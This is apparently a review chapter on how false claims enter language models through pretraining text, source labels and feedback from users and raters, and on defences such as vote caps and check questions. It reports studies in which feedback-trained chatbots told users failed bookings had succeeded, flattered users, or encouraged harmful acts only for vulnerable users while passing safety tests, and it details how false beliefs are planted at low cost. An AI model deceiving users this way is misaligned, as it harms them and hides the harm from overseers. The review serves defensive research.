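A lie can do more damage when it comes from a source that is nearly always accurate than from one known to be unreliable. In the tag experiments, false definitions with a 95% reliable tag had more effect than true ones with a mostly unreliable tag. A propagandist could easily exploit this by running a site that copies accurate news for years and then reports a massacre that never happened. A site with 999 true claims and one false one would pass an audit that judges sources by their average accuracy.

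Current models are vulnerable to the same trick in a prompt. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added one note in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models tested, between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers became wrong. The more authoritative the note sounded, the more often the models gave its answer.

Rating each source separately on each subject would reduce the damage but wouldn't catch a source's first lie. Ashkinaze and colleagues say such ratings don't exist at scale, so a model would have to learn them from its training text.

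Honest sources can also pass on falsehoods this way. A teacher training college may be right about nearly everything it publishes and still recommend matching lessons to learning styles. A model that had learned to trust such colleges would absorb this myth more readily from them than from a hoax site.

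## Telling the model where a text came from or that it is false

Models are poor at working out which sources to trust, so a trainer might label each text with its site's address, a quality score or a statement that it is false. Labeling takes little effort and keeps all the text, but most labels don't have the effect a trainer would want. Addresses can help a model learn faster without reliably making it more truthful, and a model trained on false documents usually absorbs their claims even when every document carries a warning.

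### Putting the address before the text

In ordinary pretraining, a model receives pages without their addresses, so a joke about Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him arrive as the same kind of text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website on a line above each document. The model could use the address to predict the document, but training did not reward it for predicting the address. If *c* is the address, each document contributes

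$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

to the training objective, which is the usual formula with *c* added to what the model already knows.

The researchers dropped the addresses for the last 10% of training because people who use the finished model won't normally supply one. Without an address in the prompt, a model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 56.7 for the version that dropped them at the end and 55.7 for ordinary training.

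These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average of 56.7, so adding the addresses reduced the text needed by a third. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the gain is probably not due to chance, because the average varied by about 0.1 when they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run with three different sets of text.

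The study was about learning speed, but one of the ten tests was TruthfulQA.

| Parameters | Average, ordinary | Average, with addresses | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, with addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The average score rose at every size, but the TruthfulQA score rose clearly at only one. Each test has at most 1,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points or more, so most of these differences could be noise. The 1.6-billion-parameter model also improved on TruthfulQA when it trained on two other text collections, which is mildly encouraging, but its score rose almost as much, to 37.8, when it trained on more ordinary text.

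### Steering with an address

Once a model has trained with web addresses, a user can put one before a question to get answers like that site's. On a test of common-sense knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with 4chan's. Wikipedia's address made the model's writing much less toxic.

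The address doesn't have to be real. For TruthfulQA, Gao and colleagues invented a site called Fact Check Fun. Its address raised the score of the model trained with addresses above the text from 38.5 to 40.1. It also raised the score of the ordinary model, trained without them, from 35.2 to 37.1, a slightly larger gain. The benefit apparently came from the words in the name and not from anything the first model had learned about labelled sources.

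### Scrambled addresses and quality scores

The average was again 56.7 when the researchers replaced each address with a random string, so the labels only had to show which pages belonged together, not that a page came from Wikipedia. Labels giving just the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less (56.2), while short topic descriptions written by another model worked nearly as well as addresses (56.6).

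Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups of pages are useful and concentrate on them, or it may organise its training text better without rating any group's usefulness. Only the first would resemble trust, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two.

If grouping texts is what matters, a trainer could give all 150 sites of the Pravda network the same random label. The model could then connect copies that seem unrelated because their addresses differ. Nobody appears to have tried this. A random label carries no reputation, so the model would still have to learn from the corpus that the group is unreliable. This worked only weakly in the experiments with random tags.

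Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and left the label blank for a random 10% of the text instead of dropping labels at the end of training. The table gives the average over nine tests, none of which measured truthfulness.

| Label | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
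|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Full address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |

Only the web address helped, and only when the prompt contained worked examples. With those examples, a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the result of Gao and colleagues. Their version of that recipe averaged 46.7 with examples, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, the models and the testing software may explain the discrepancy.

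The quality score is the closest thing in this comparison to a credibility rating, so its failure is discouraging. But it measured how educational a page was, on a scale from 0 to 5, not how accurate. The pages had also already been chosen for quality, so their scores may have varied too little to be informative. A label based on each site's record of false claims might do better, but that is a guess.

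Fan and colleagues also found a way to strengthen a label's influence while the model writes. For each possible next word *x*, they compare its probability with and without the label, then exaggerate the difference:

$$P_{\text{guided}}(x) \propto P(x \mid \text{no label}) \left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{label})}{P(x \mid \text{no label})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Setting *γ* to 1 gives the label its ordinary effect, and the researchers mostly used 1.5. If the label raises a word's probability from 10% to 20%, a *γ* of 1.5 raises it to about 28% before rescaling. Topic and format labels had not sped up training, but they were effective for steering the model this way. With a label for reliable sites, the method would exaggerate whatever those sites have in common, which could include the learning-styles myth.

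### Protecting useful facts from junk

Much of the case for labelling sources comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, whose experiments with invented biographies showed that marking useful text prevented most of the damage from junk. They measured knowledge in bits, with each biography holding about 47.6 bits of details such as birth date, university and employer. A well-trained model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

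At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store about 2.1 million biographies. Junk that cut this by a factor of 20 would leave room for about 105,000. The marker reduced the loss to a factor of 2, which would allow about a million. This is a reason to label good sources even if the labels do nothing about lies, because the model may otherwise fail to retain facts from a careful reference work when it also trains on junk.

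Real addresses are a much harder case because the web has millions of sites, whereas the experiment had one kind of useful text and one kind of junk. In the collection that Gao and colleagues used, the most common 0.2% of addresses supplied about 42% of the documents. Labelling only those sites and marking the rest "unknown" gave an average score of 56.4, lower than labelling every site, so the rare addresses helped too.

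### Planting a false claim

A warning states outright how reliable a text is, whereas an address leaves the model to infer it. The best tests of warnings come from safety research that deliberately plants false beliefs in models, for example about their own situation, to study how those beliefs affect their behavior.

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which means finetuning a model on many machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true. In the procedure described in *Believe It or Not*, the researchers first write a detailed account of a world in which the claim holds, with background and consequences. A language model then proposes kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news reports, writes the documents and revises them. In the main experiments, the researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens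 for each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers planted 24 false claims, which they divided into four groups by plausibility:

- events after the model's training text ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
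- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Planting a claim usually takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. Writing all 40,000 documents cost about $80 per claim with one model and $16 with a cheaper one, so money would not stop a propagandist. The Pravda network's 2024 output equaled 90 such sets, but the network spreads its articles over many stories. The experiment also used finetuning, with the planted claim filling half of the training text.

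The models applied the planted beliefs to other tasks as well as repeating them. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, used the false figure when writing code for a smart oven and estimating bakeries' maintenance costs. Telling the models that someone had just finetuned them on something false made little difference, and neither did four rounds of argument with a second model, except on egregious claims. Letting a model reason for longer did not help either, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed the claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

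### Warning the model that a document is false

In an appendix, the researchers report a test in which they put a warning at the top of every document. The short version described the document as synthetic and inserted into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and identified the untrue parts.

Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers showed the models a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models recognized the warning and answered that the document was false. During training, however, they either didn't apply the warnings or applied them and learned the claims anyway.

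More conspicuous warnings also failed, including one that called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". Before planting a claim, the researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article that explained synthetic document finetuning, but this did not stop the model from adopting the claim.

In the standard recipe, each document begins with a neutral label, a short tag that the model is not trained to predict. Training with this tag and the ordinary web pages made the finished model much less likely to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations, but the model believed the claim about as strongly as before. A trainer who labels a hoax site's pages might therefore get a model that rarely brings up the site's stories but confirms them when asked. The label would seem to have worked if the trainer only counted how often the model mentioned the stories.

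Mayne and colleagues found the same weakness in separate experiments. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports that training on documents without warnings raised a Qwen model's average belief in six false claims from 2.5% to 92.4%. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal. The researchers then added warnings about whole documents or particular sentences. Average belief was still about 84% when warnings came before and after every sentence that made the claim and took up 40% of the text, according to *When 'This Is False' Doesn't Stick* (2026), a podcast episode about the work.

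The exception for egregious falsehoods in *Believe It or Not* may be narrower than it looks. Its egregious claims contradict basic science or history. Most people would also call it egregiously false that Ed Sheeran won a gold medal in a race, but that is physically possible. A trainer shouldn't count on a model rejecting a labelled claim because the claim is silly.

It is unclear why warnings fail. A reader's comment on *Negation neglect*, a forum page about the experiments, suggests that models may see so much text calling things "fake news" in pretraining that they learn to discount such labels. A simpler possibility is that the training objective requires a model to make Ed Sheeran's medal more probable in order to predict a document about it, even when the document starts with a warning.

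### Stating the truth, or asking the model to pretend

Corrections worked better than warnings. In *When 'This Is False' Doesn't Stick*, average belief fell from about 89% to about 40% when the documents said that people sometimes wrongly think Ed Sheeran won but that Noah Lyles did. That is still far too high, but it is roughly what the frequency formula would predict. A document that names both men contains one false answer and one true one, so a model that reproduced those frequencies would choose the false one half the time.

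This matters for fact-checking sites, which repeat falsehoods to deny them. An article that only calls a story false might teach a model to believe it, while one that also says what happened should do less harm. The proposal to keep misinformation in the training text with a label saying it is false also looks less promising, because the label would probably need to contain the right answer. For an invented massacre, the only right answer may be that nothing happened.

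Of the approaches tested in *Believe It or Not*, only training the model to pretend fully prevented it from believing the false claims. The researchers turned the documents into conversations. Each began with an instruction that listed the false facts, labelled them as false and required the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the claims.

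A similar instruction was less effective when they put it above documents instead of conversations. It blocked belief in the egregious claims but only partly blocked belief in the others. The researchers think that a request to pretend makes the model learn the claims as part of a role, without changing how it normally answers. If that is right, a trainer could present a propaganda article as the reply to a request to imitate a propagandist. The model would still learn what such articles contain, which might help it recognise them. So far the evidence covers only invented claims in finetuning, and turning millions of web pages into conversations for pretraining would be expensive.

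### Teaching a model what a tag means

A warning in plain English relies on the model applying what it already knows about warnings. A trainer could instead use examples to teach the model what a tag means. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses this method for the opposite purpose, to try to make a model believe any claim inside a special tag.

Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in a tag above it. They then put new claims in the tag and asked simple questions. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. The original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had apparently learned a general rule about the tag, since it had never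 trained on the claims in the test. When a user argued back, the belief was weaker than with ordinary synthetic document finetuning.

Sutradhar and Roger also wanted the model to ignore the claims when the prompt had no tag. They tested three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. At the lowest rate, training did not change how much the model believed the claims when the tag was absent. At twice that rate or more, the model began to believe them even without the tag.

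That looks like a way to train on false text without absorbing it, but the tag may not be the reason it worked. Each claim appeared in about 500 documents in the main training set, and planting a claim usually takes 2,000 or more. A claim from a prolific liar could appear in many more documents. The leak at higher learning rates suggests that the tag offers little protection when the training on each claim is strong enough.

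The study did not include a tag for doubt. A trainer could build one by tagging false claims and following them with questions whose correct answers contradict the claims. The results suggest using many different claims, because the model learned the rule much better from 10,000 than from 100. They also suggest mixing in untagged material. Sutradhar and Roger added tagged true facts and untagged ordinary questions to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood or affecting unrelated answers.

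### Naming the source when the model answers

Labels can also go in the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web normally has each page's address there. *The SMeL Test* found in August 2025 that some leading models made little use of this information. The test documents described invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. Each document came with an address, and the models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction and the trustworthy one, if there was one, was Encyclopaedia Britannica.

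| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bad source gives an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| The two sources disagree | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Write a summary from both | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

In the first task, the right response was "I don't know". The models evidently distinguished between the sources but had trouble withholding an answer when only the bad source gave one.

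The kind of bad source also made a large difference. When models wrote summaries from Britannica and Reddit, the Reddit post influenced 57% of Gemini's summaries and 61% of o3's. With 4chan in place of Reddit, the figures were 7% and 41%. Some of the models' trust in Reddit may be reasonable, since Reddit can be informative, but the instructions were to leave such material out.

A model can notice a label and then gradually stop applying it as it reasons. In one case, Gemini noted early in a long chain of reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was creative writing and needed support from another source. It later drafted a sentence about grants that only the story mentioned, and it named the grant programme in its final summary.

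These models are all well over a year old, and their successors may do better. But in more recent experiments with models up to GPT-5, a named site's reliability also had almost no effect on how far a model changed its answer.

*The SMeL Test* proposes pretraining with addresses as a remedy, because models otherwise have to learn about sources mainly from their style. Gao and colleagues did not study how such pretraining interacts with the later stages that produce a chatbot, so whether it would help there is still an open question. Rewarding the right behaviour may be more direct. After their finetuning, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using tagged claims without mentioning the tag, and it then mentioned the tag less often with claims it had never seen. A trainer could instead reward a model for answering "I don't know" when its only source is a bad one. The model would need practice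 with many kinds of source, or it might learn to distrust only one kind, such as fan fiction.

### Choosing a label and checking it

On this evidence, a trainer can use source addresses to speed up learning and influence style, but should not expect them or a general quality score to keep out lies. Warning the model that a document is false is not a safe substitute for removing it. A correction works better than a warning alone when the true answer is known, and asking the model to pretend works best for text that the trainer wants to keep. Naming a source in a prompt helps mainly when the prompt also contains a better source that contradicts it.

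A trainer can test any label with little compute by training two copies of a small model on the same documents about invented claims, one copy with the label and one without. The claims should be plausible, because warnings seem to work better on claims that contradict basic science. The trainer then questions both copies without the label in the prompt, and includes indirect questions that never mention the claim. With 100 claims, a fall in belief from 90% to 40% would be too large to be chance, but a fall to 84% could easily be chance, because the difference has a standard error of about five points.

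The test should use as many documents per claim as a determined liar would publish, since a label that keeps a model from believing a claim repeated in 500 documents may fail at 10,000. It should also include true claims under the same label. In the example corpus, more than half of the text that the imperfect classifier flagged came from honest sources, so a label strong enough to keep the model from learning lies would also keep it from learning from a lot of accurate text.

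Finally, the label has to come from the trainer. If it is a line of plain text above each page, a dishonest site can print Wikipedia's address at the top of its own articles. Fan and colleagues enclosed their labels between two special symbols, and a trainer can delete any copies of such symbols from the pages themselves. Using random strings instead of addresses adds further protection, because a site can't forge a label it doesn't know.

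## Dishonest users and raters in feedback training

Filters, weights and labels act on text that other people have published. Feedback comes from raters whom the developer pays to compare answers, or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply. These people are few, so each can have a lot of influence. If 100 raters equally split 155,000 comparisons, about as many as Driss and colleagues used, each rater would supply 1% of the total. A publisher would need a million pages to supply 1% of a corpus of 100 million pages.

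A judgment also has wider effects than a page, because it trains the reward model, which then scores huge numbers of new answers. One rater's habits can therefore affect questions that the rater never saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the usual mathematical model of preferences assumes all raters judge by the same standard, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

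### Honest feedback that rewards a falsehood

Even honest feedback can make a model less truthful. In one experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), simulated users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. After training on this feedback, the chatbot told them that the booking had succeeded. The users reported their satisfaction accurately, but they were satisfied because they falsely believed the ticket was booked.

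Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check.

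### Wrong answers on one subject, dishonesty on others

The people who write example answers for finetuning are another small group of sources. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on wrong answers about one subject makes it dishonest on others. They finetuned models on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers, then tested them on parts of MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The table gives honesty scores on one part, "provided facts", where higher is better.

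| Finetuning answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 58.8 | 32.1 |
| Finance, correct | 49.3 | 64.2 | 39.1 |
| Finance, subtly wrong | 21.2 | 24.1 | 20.8 |
| Finance, severely wrong | 15.0 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Law, correct | 52.6 | 65.7 | 39.1 |
| Law, subtly wrong | 20.1 | 26.6 | 8.4 |
| Law, severely wrong | 11.7 | 16.8 | 9.5 |

These large falls occur in all three models, but scores rose in other combinations. On MASK's disinformation questions, Qwen3 32B scored 36.8 after correct maths answers and 88.0 after severely wrong ones. The same bad answers can therefore make a model look less honest on one set of questions and more honest on another.

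Hu and colleagues then mixed wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary instructions and replies. A 1% mixture, or about 100 wrong answers, cut Qwen2.5's "provided facts" score by 25% compared with the original model, and by more than 30% compared with a control copy finetuned on the clean data alone.

For Llama, the paper's text reports a fall of 8%, which doesn't match its detailed results. There, the 1% mixture scored 50.4, the original model 47.8 and the clean control 62.8, so the mixture's score was slightly higher than the original's but 20% lower than the control's. The control is the better comparison because it separates the effect of the wrong answers from that of finetuning. The published percentages fit a test of 274 questions, which would make the 12-point gap between the mixture and the control nearly three times its standard error, so the gap is probably real.

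Finetuning on clean data alone lowered Llama's score on MASK's questions about statistics from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1% wrong answers to the mixture made no further difference. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have missed the damage.

### How much of this is noise

A second test, DeceptionBench, gave much less consistent results. It counts cases in which a model's reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer contradicts that belief. The table gives these deception rates in per cent; lower is better. The last column uses a different set of ordinary instructions.

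| Wrong answers in the mixture | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 0% (clean control) | 25.7 | 18.9 | 25.2 |
| 2% | – | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 | 25.4 |
| 30% | 30.6 | – | 19.2 |
| 50% | 26.7 | – | 25.4 |

Llama was 4.6 points less deceptive with 5% wrong answers than with none, but this difference is too small to show that a few wrong answers help. The test has only about 180 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions. The middle column rises steadily, but the last one doesn't. Swapping one clean set of instructions for another also changed the control's score by 6.3 points, so differences of a few points on this test are very weak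 evidence of an effect.

The same caution applies to Hu and colleagues' experiment with biased users. They had one model play users and Llama 3.1 8B play an AI therapist in 50 scenarios. In one, a recovering alcoholic wants to start drinking again. Benign users wanted help, while biased users rewarded replies that went along with their harmful wishes. The users rated about 20,000 conversations, and the researchers finetuned Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated ones.

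The deception rate was 26.9% for the original model, 27.9% after training with no biased users, and 30.5% after training with 10% biased users, so the biased users account for at most 2.6 points of the 3.6-point rise. The rate was lower with 20% biased users, at 28.8%, but reached 33.5% when half the users were biased and 36.5% when all were. The upward trend looks real, though even the difference between none and all is less than twice its standard error.

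### The same tests on larger models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at the same laboratory, repeated the tests on four models with 27 to 235 billion parameters. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, they report that subtle errors often did as much harm as severe ones, and sometimes more. When they reduced the wrong medical answers in the mixture from 50% to 1%, dishonesty declined in every model but stayed high. At 1%, dishonesty was still up by roughly 30% for Qwen3-235B and 24% for Seed-OSS-36B.

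This rise is relative to the original models. In the earlier work, clean finetuning alone changed Llama's score on the same questions by 15 points, so the wrong answers may not have caused all of the rise. Training on conversations that biased users liked also produced more dishonesty than training on ones normal users liked. The gap was smaller when the training also used disliked conversations as examples to avoid.

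These results suggest that increasing size is unlikely to solve the problem, but they come from one laboratory using one training method. The researchers again simulated the users, and they did not test large-scale training with a reward model, the method developers commonly use to train on human feedback.

### Misleading only the users who reward it

A chatbot can learn to mislead a few people while treating everyone else well. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations about personal problems in which 2% of users would reward encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by descriptions of their character in the conversation, and it still behaved this way when those descriptions no longer called the vulnerable users gullible.

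Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as before training. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even at up to 75% of the training data. The added examples did improve scores on the safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded and began talking them out of booking, which was harder for the second model to detect.

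The 2% was a setting in a simulation, so it doesn't estimate how many real people would reward such replies. Paid raters are also harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

### One user's votes

A user can also mislead the developer on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated one user who voted for false answers, and mixed 200 examples from this user with ordinary feedback to make a training set of 2,000. On two-option questions about an invented animal, a 7-billion-parameter model went from choosing the false option 5% of the time to 65%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the votes may have weakened the correct belief more than they planted a false one.

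False financial news had a stronger effect, raising the rate from 34% to about 81%. The rate was still 73% when the researchers mixed just 100 dishonest votes with 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of dishonest votes mattered more than their share, as with the gibberish documents in pretraining.

Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to influence. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them dishonest, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the news. It took 5,000 dishonest votes out of 10,000 to get false claims into 16% of answers. Insecure code spread more easily, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after 200 dishonest votes.

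A second training method, direct preference optimisation, produced much smaller effects of about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues tested small open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards they lack. On these results, one user could plausibly shift which option a model picks, but would have trouble making it give everyone a false fact in answer to an open-ended question.

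### Capping each person's votes

A cap on votes per user is the natural first defence because it works before anyone knows who is lying. Suppose 50 users each vote once between a chatbot's true and false answers to a question, and the true answer wins 35 to 15. If another user then votes for the false answer 40 times in separate conversations, the false answer leads 55 to 35.

The standard preference model gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that

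$$P(\text{true answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}})}}$$

The reward gap that best fits the votes is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for the true answer to votes for the false one. Without a cap, the gap is ln(35/55) = −0.45, so training favours the false answer. If at most three votes per person count, the gap is ln(35/18) = +0.66, so training favours the true one.

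| Situation | Votes for the true answer | Votes for the false answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 35 | 55 | false |
| Cap of three | 35 | 18 | true |
| Cap of three, but the liar has seven accounts | 35 | 36 | false |
| Cap of three, but 30 of the 50 honest users prefer the falsehood | 20 | 33 | false |

The third row shows why a cap has to apply to each person, which requires a way to recognise accounts that belong to the same person. The last row is the sycophancy problem, which no cap can solve. A cap on total votes would waste the work of careful paid raters, who may make thousands of judgments, so it makes more sense to limit votes on any one question or topic.

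The evidence for caps is indirect. If the number of dishonest votes determines the damage, as Hillel and colleagues found, then a cap forces a liar to find more accounts to do the same harm. Theory also supports limiting each rater's influence. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single rater who misreports strategically can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

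One proposed method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. If five raters' estimates of an answer's value are 1, 2, 2, 3 and an exaggerated 50, the mean is 11.6 but the median is 2. Under certain assumptions, raters gain little by misreporting, and the result approaches the best possible one as raters and data increase. Without these assumptions, any method that gives none of *k* raters a reason to misreport can end up achieving only 1/*k* of the best possible result, or 2% with 50 raters.

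Limiting what raters can express may help too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that raters gain nothing by misreporting in an idealised case where they can misreport only which answer is better, not how strongly they prefer it.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can also mix in questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose a rater sees 20 of them, each with two options, and must get at least 16 right. A rater who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of passing, while one who answers each question correctly 95% of the time has about a 99.7% chance.

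Check questions identify careless raters better when raters can't spot them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 paid raters. Some check questions contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. Others were ordinary comparisons on which an existing reward model was very confident. The researchers compared raters who got every check question right with those who missed at least one. Accuracy on the remaining questions differed more between the two groups when the checks were ordinary comparisons.

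Choosing questions by a reward model's confidence takes little effort, and in most of the six datasets examined, the tenth of the model's judgments with the highest confidence matched human judgments over 90% of the time. But a reward model can also be confident about a popular myth, so for truthfulness the developer would need questions with independently checked answers.

Raters who know about the checks may do just enough work to pass. The researchers prove that the uncertainty in a pass-or-fail bonus then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* ln *n*), where *n* is the number of check questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore cuts the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.4. If raters' effort stayed fixed, it would fall exponentially. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred check questions.

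These checks catch lazy raters better than dishonest ones. A rater who is careful about everything except vaccines will pass easily if vaccines come up in only 2% of questions, because a random set of 20 checks would include no vaccine questions about two-thirds of the time. A developer worried about particular falsehoods should add extra checks on those subjects.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

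When several people rate the same answers, their agreement gives further evidence of how reliable each rater is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to raters who can prefer either answer or call a tie. The method estimates each rater's accuracy and the most likely verdict for each pair of answers.

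The method then gives contested pairs less weight in training. It splits the vote between the two answers in proportion to the accuracy scores of the raters on each side, leaving out ties, and calculates the entropy *H*, which is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

where *λ* controls how sharply weights differ. If *λ* is 0.5 and five raters are equally accurate, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.53. The weight never drops below a half, so even an evenly split pair keeps considerable influence.

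Huang and colleagues report that their method does better on alignment benchmarks than standard preference training. The method can mark down honest raters who reject a popular myth, as can happen with honest websites. Checking these raters' answers to questions with known answers could help prevent this.

Judgments about which raters to trust can change the training data substantially. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. But consistent raters are not necessarily honest, since a committed liar may be the most consistent rater.

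### Keeping some raters out of training

The last defence is to reserve a group of raters whose judgments never enter training. If the training raters keep scoring the model higher but the reserved raters don't, the model has probably learned to please those particular training raters.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the reserved raters need to know more than ordinary users do. Before releasing the sycophantic update, the company let a small number of users try it. They seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. More users of the same kind would presumably have liked the update too. Similarly, a reserved rater in the booking experiment would need to see whether the booking had gone through.

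A random sample may also miss harm to a small group. If a model misleads only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations will include about two with those users, and there is a 13% chance that it will include none. Reserved raters should therefore spend part of their time on conversations with the kinds of user who gave unusually high ratings. The developer can best arrange this, because outsiders don't normally have the training conversations.

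## Testing whether a model became more truthful

Most of the experiments described so far tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, MASK or questions written for the experiment, and these tests measure different things. A trainer who picks the wrong one can miss an improvement or report one that didn't happen.

### TruthfulQA and its weaknesses

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of common misconceptions, has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. A person with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time, and the best model did so 58% of the time.

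An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so a model that always said "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately. The person's answers were both true and informative 87% of the time, compared with 21% for the best model. Reporting truthfulness alone could make a filter look successful when the model has only become more evasive.

Grading free answers takes people or a specially trained judge model, so most papers use a multiple-choice version. The model counts as right if it gives the true option a higher probability than any of the false ones. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, examined the errors of Llama 3.1 405B in this format and concluded that the model might have been factually correct on more than 200 questions marked wrong, about a quarter of the test. An option can get a high probability because its tone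 resembles the model's own writing. Some reference answers are also out of date, such as the claim that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which Thailand made untrue for a time.

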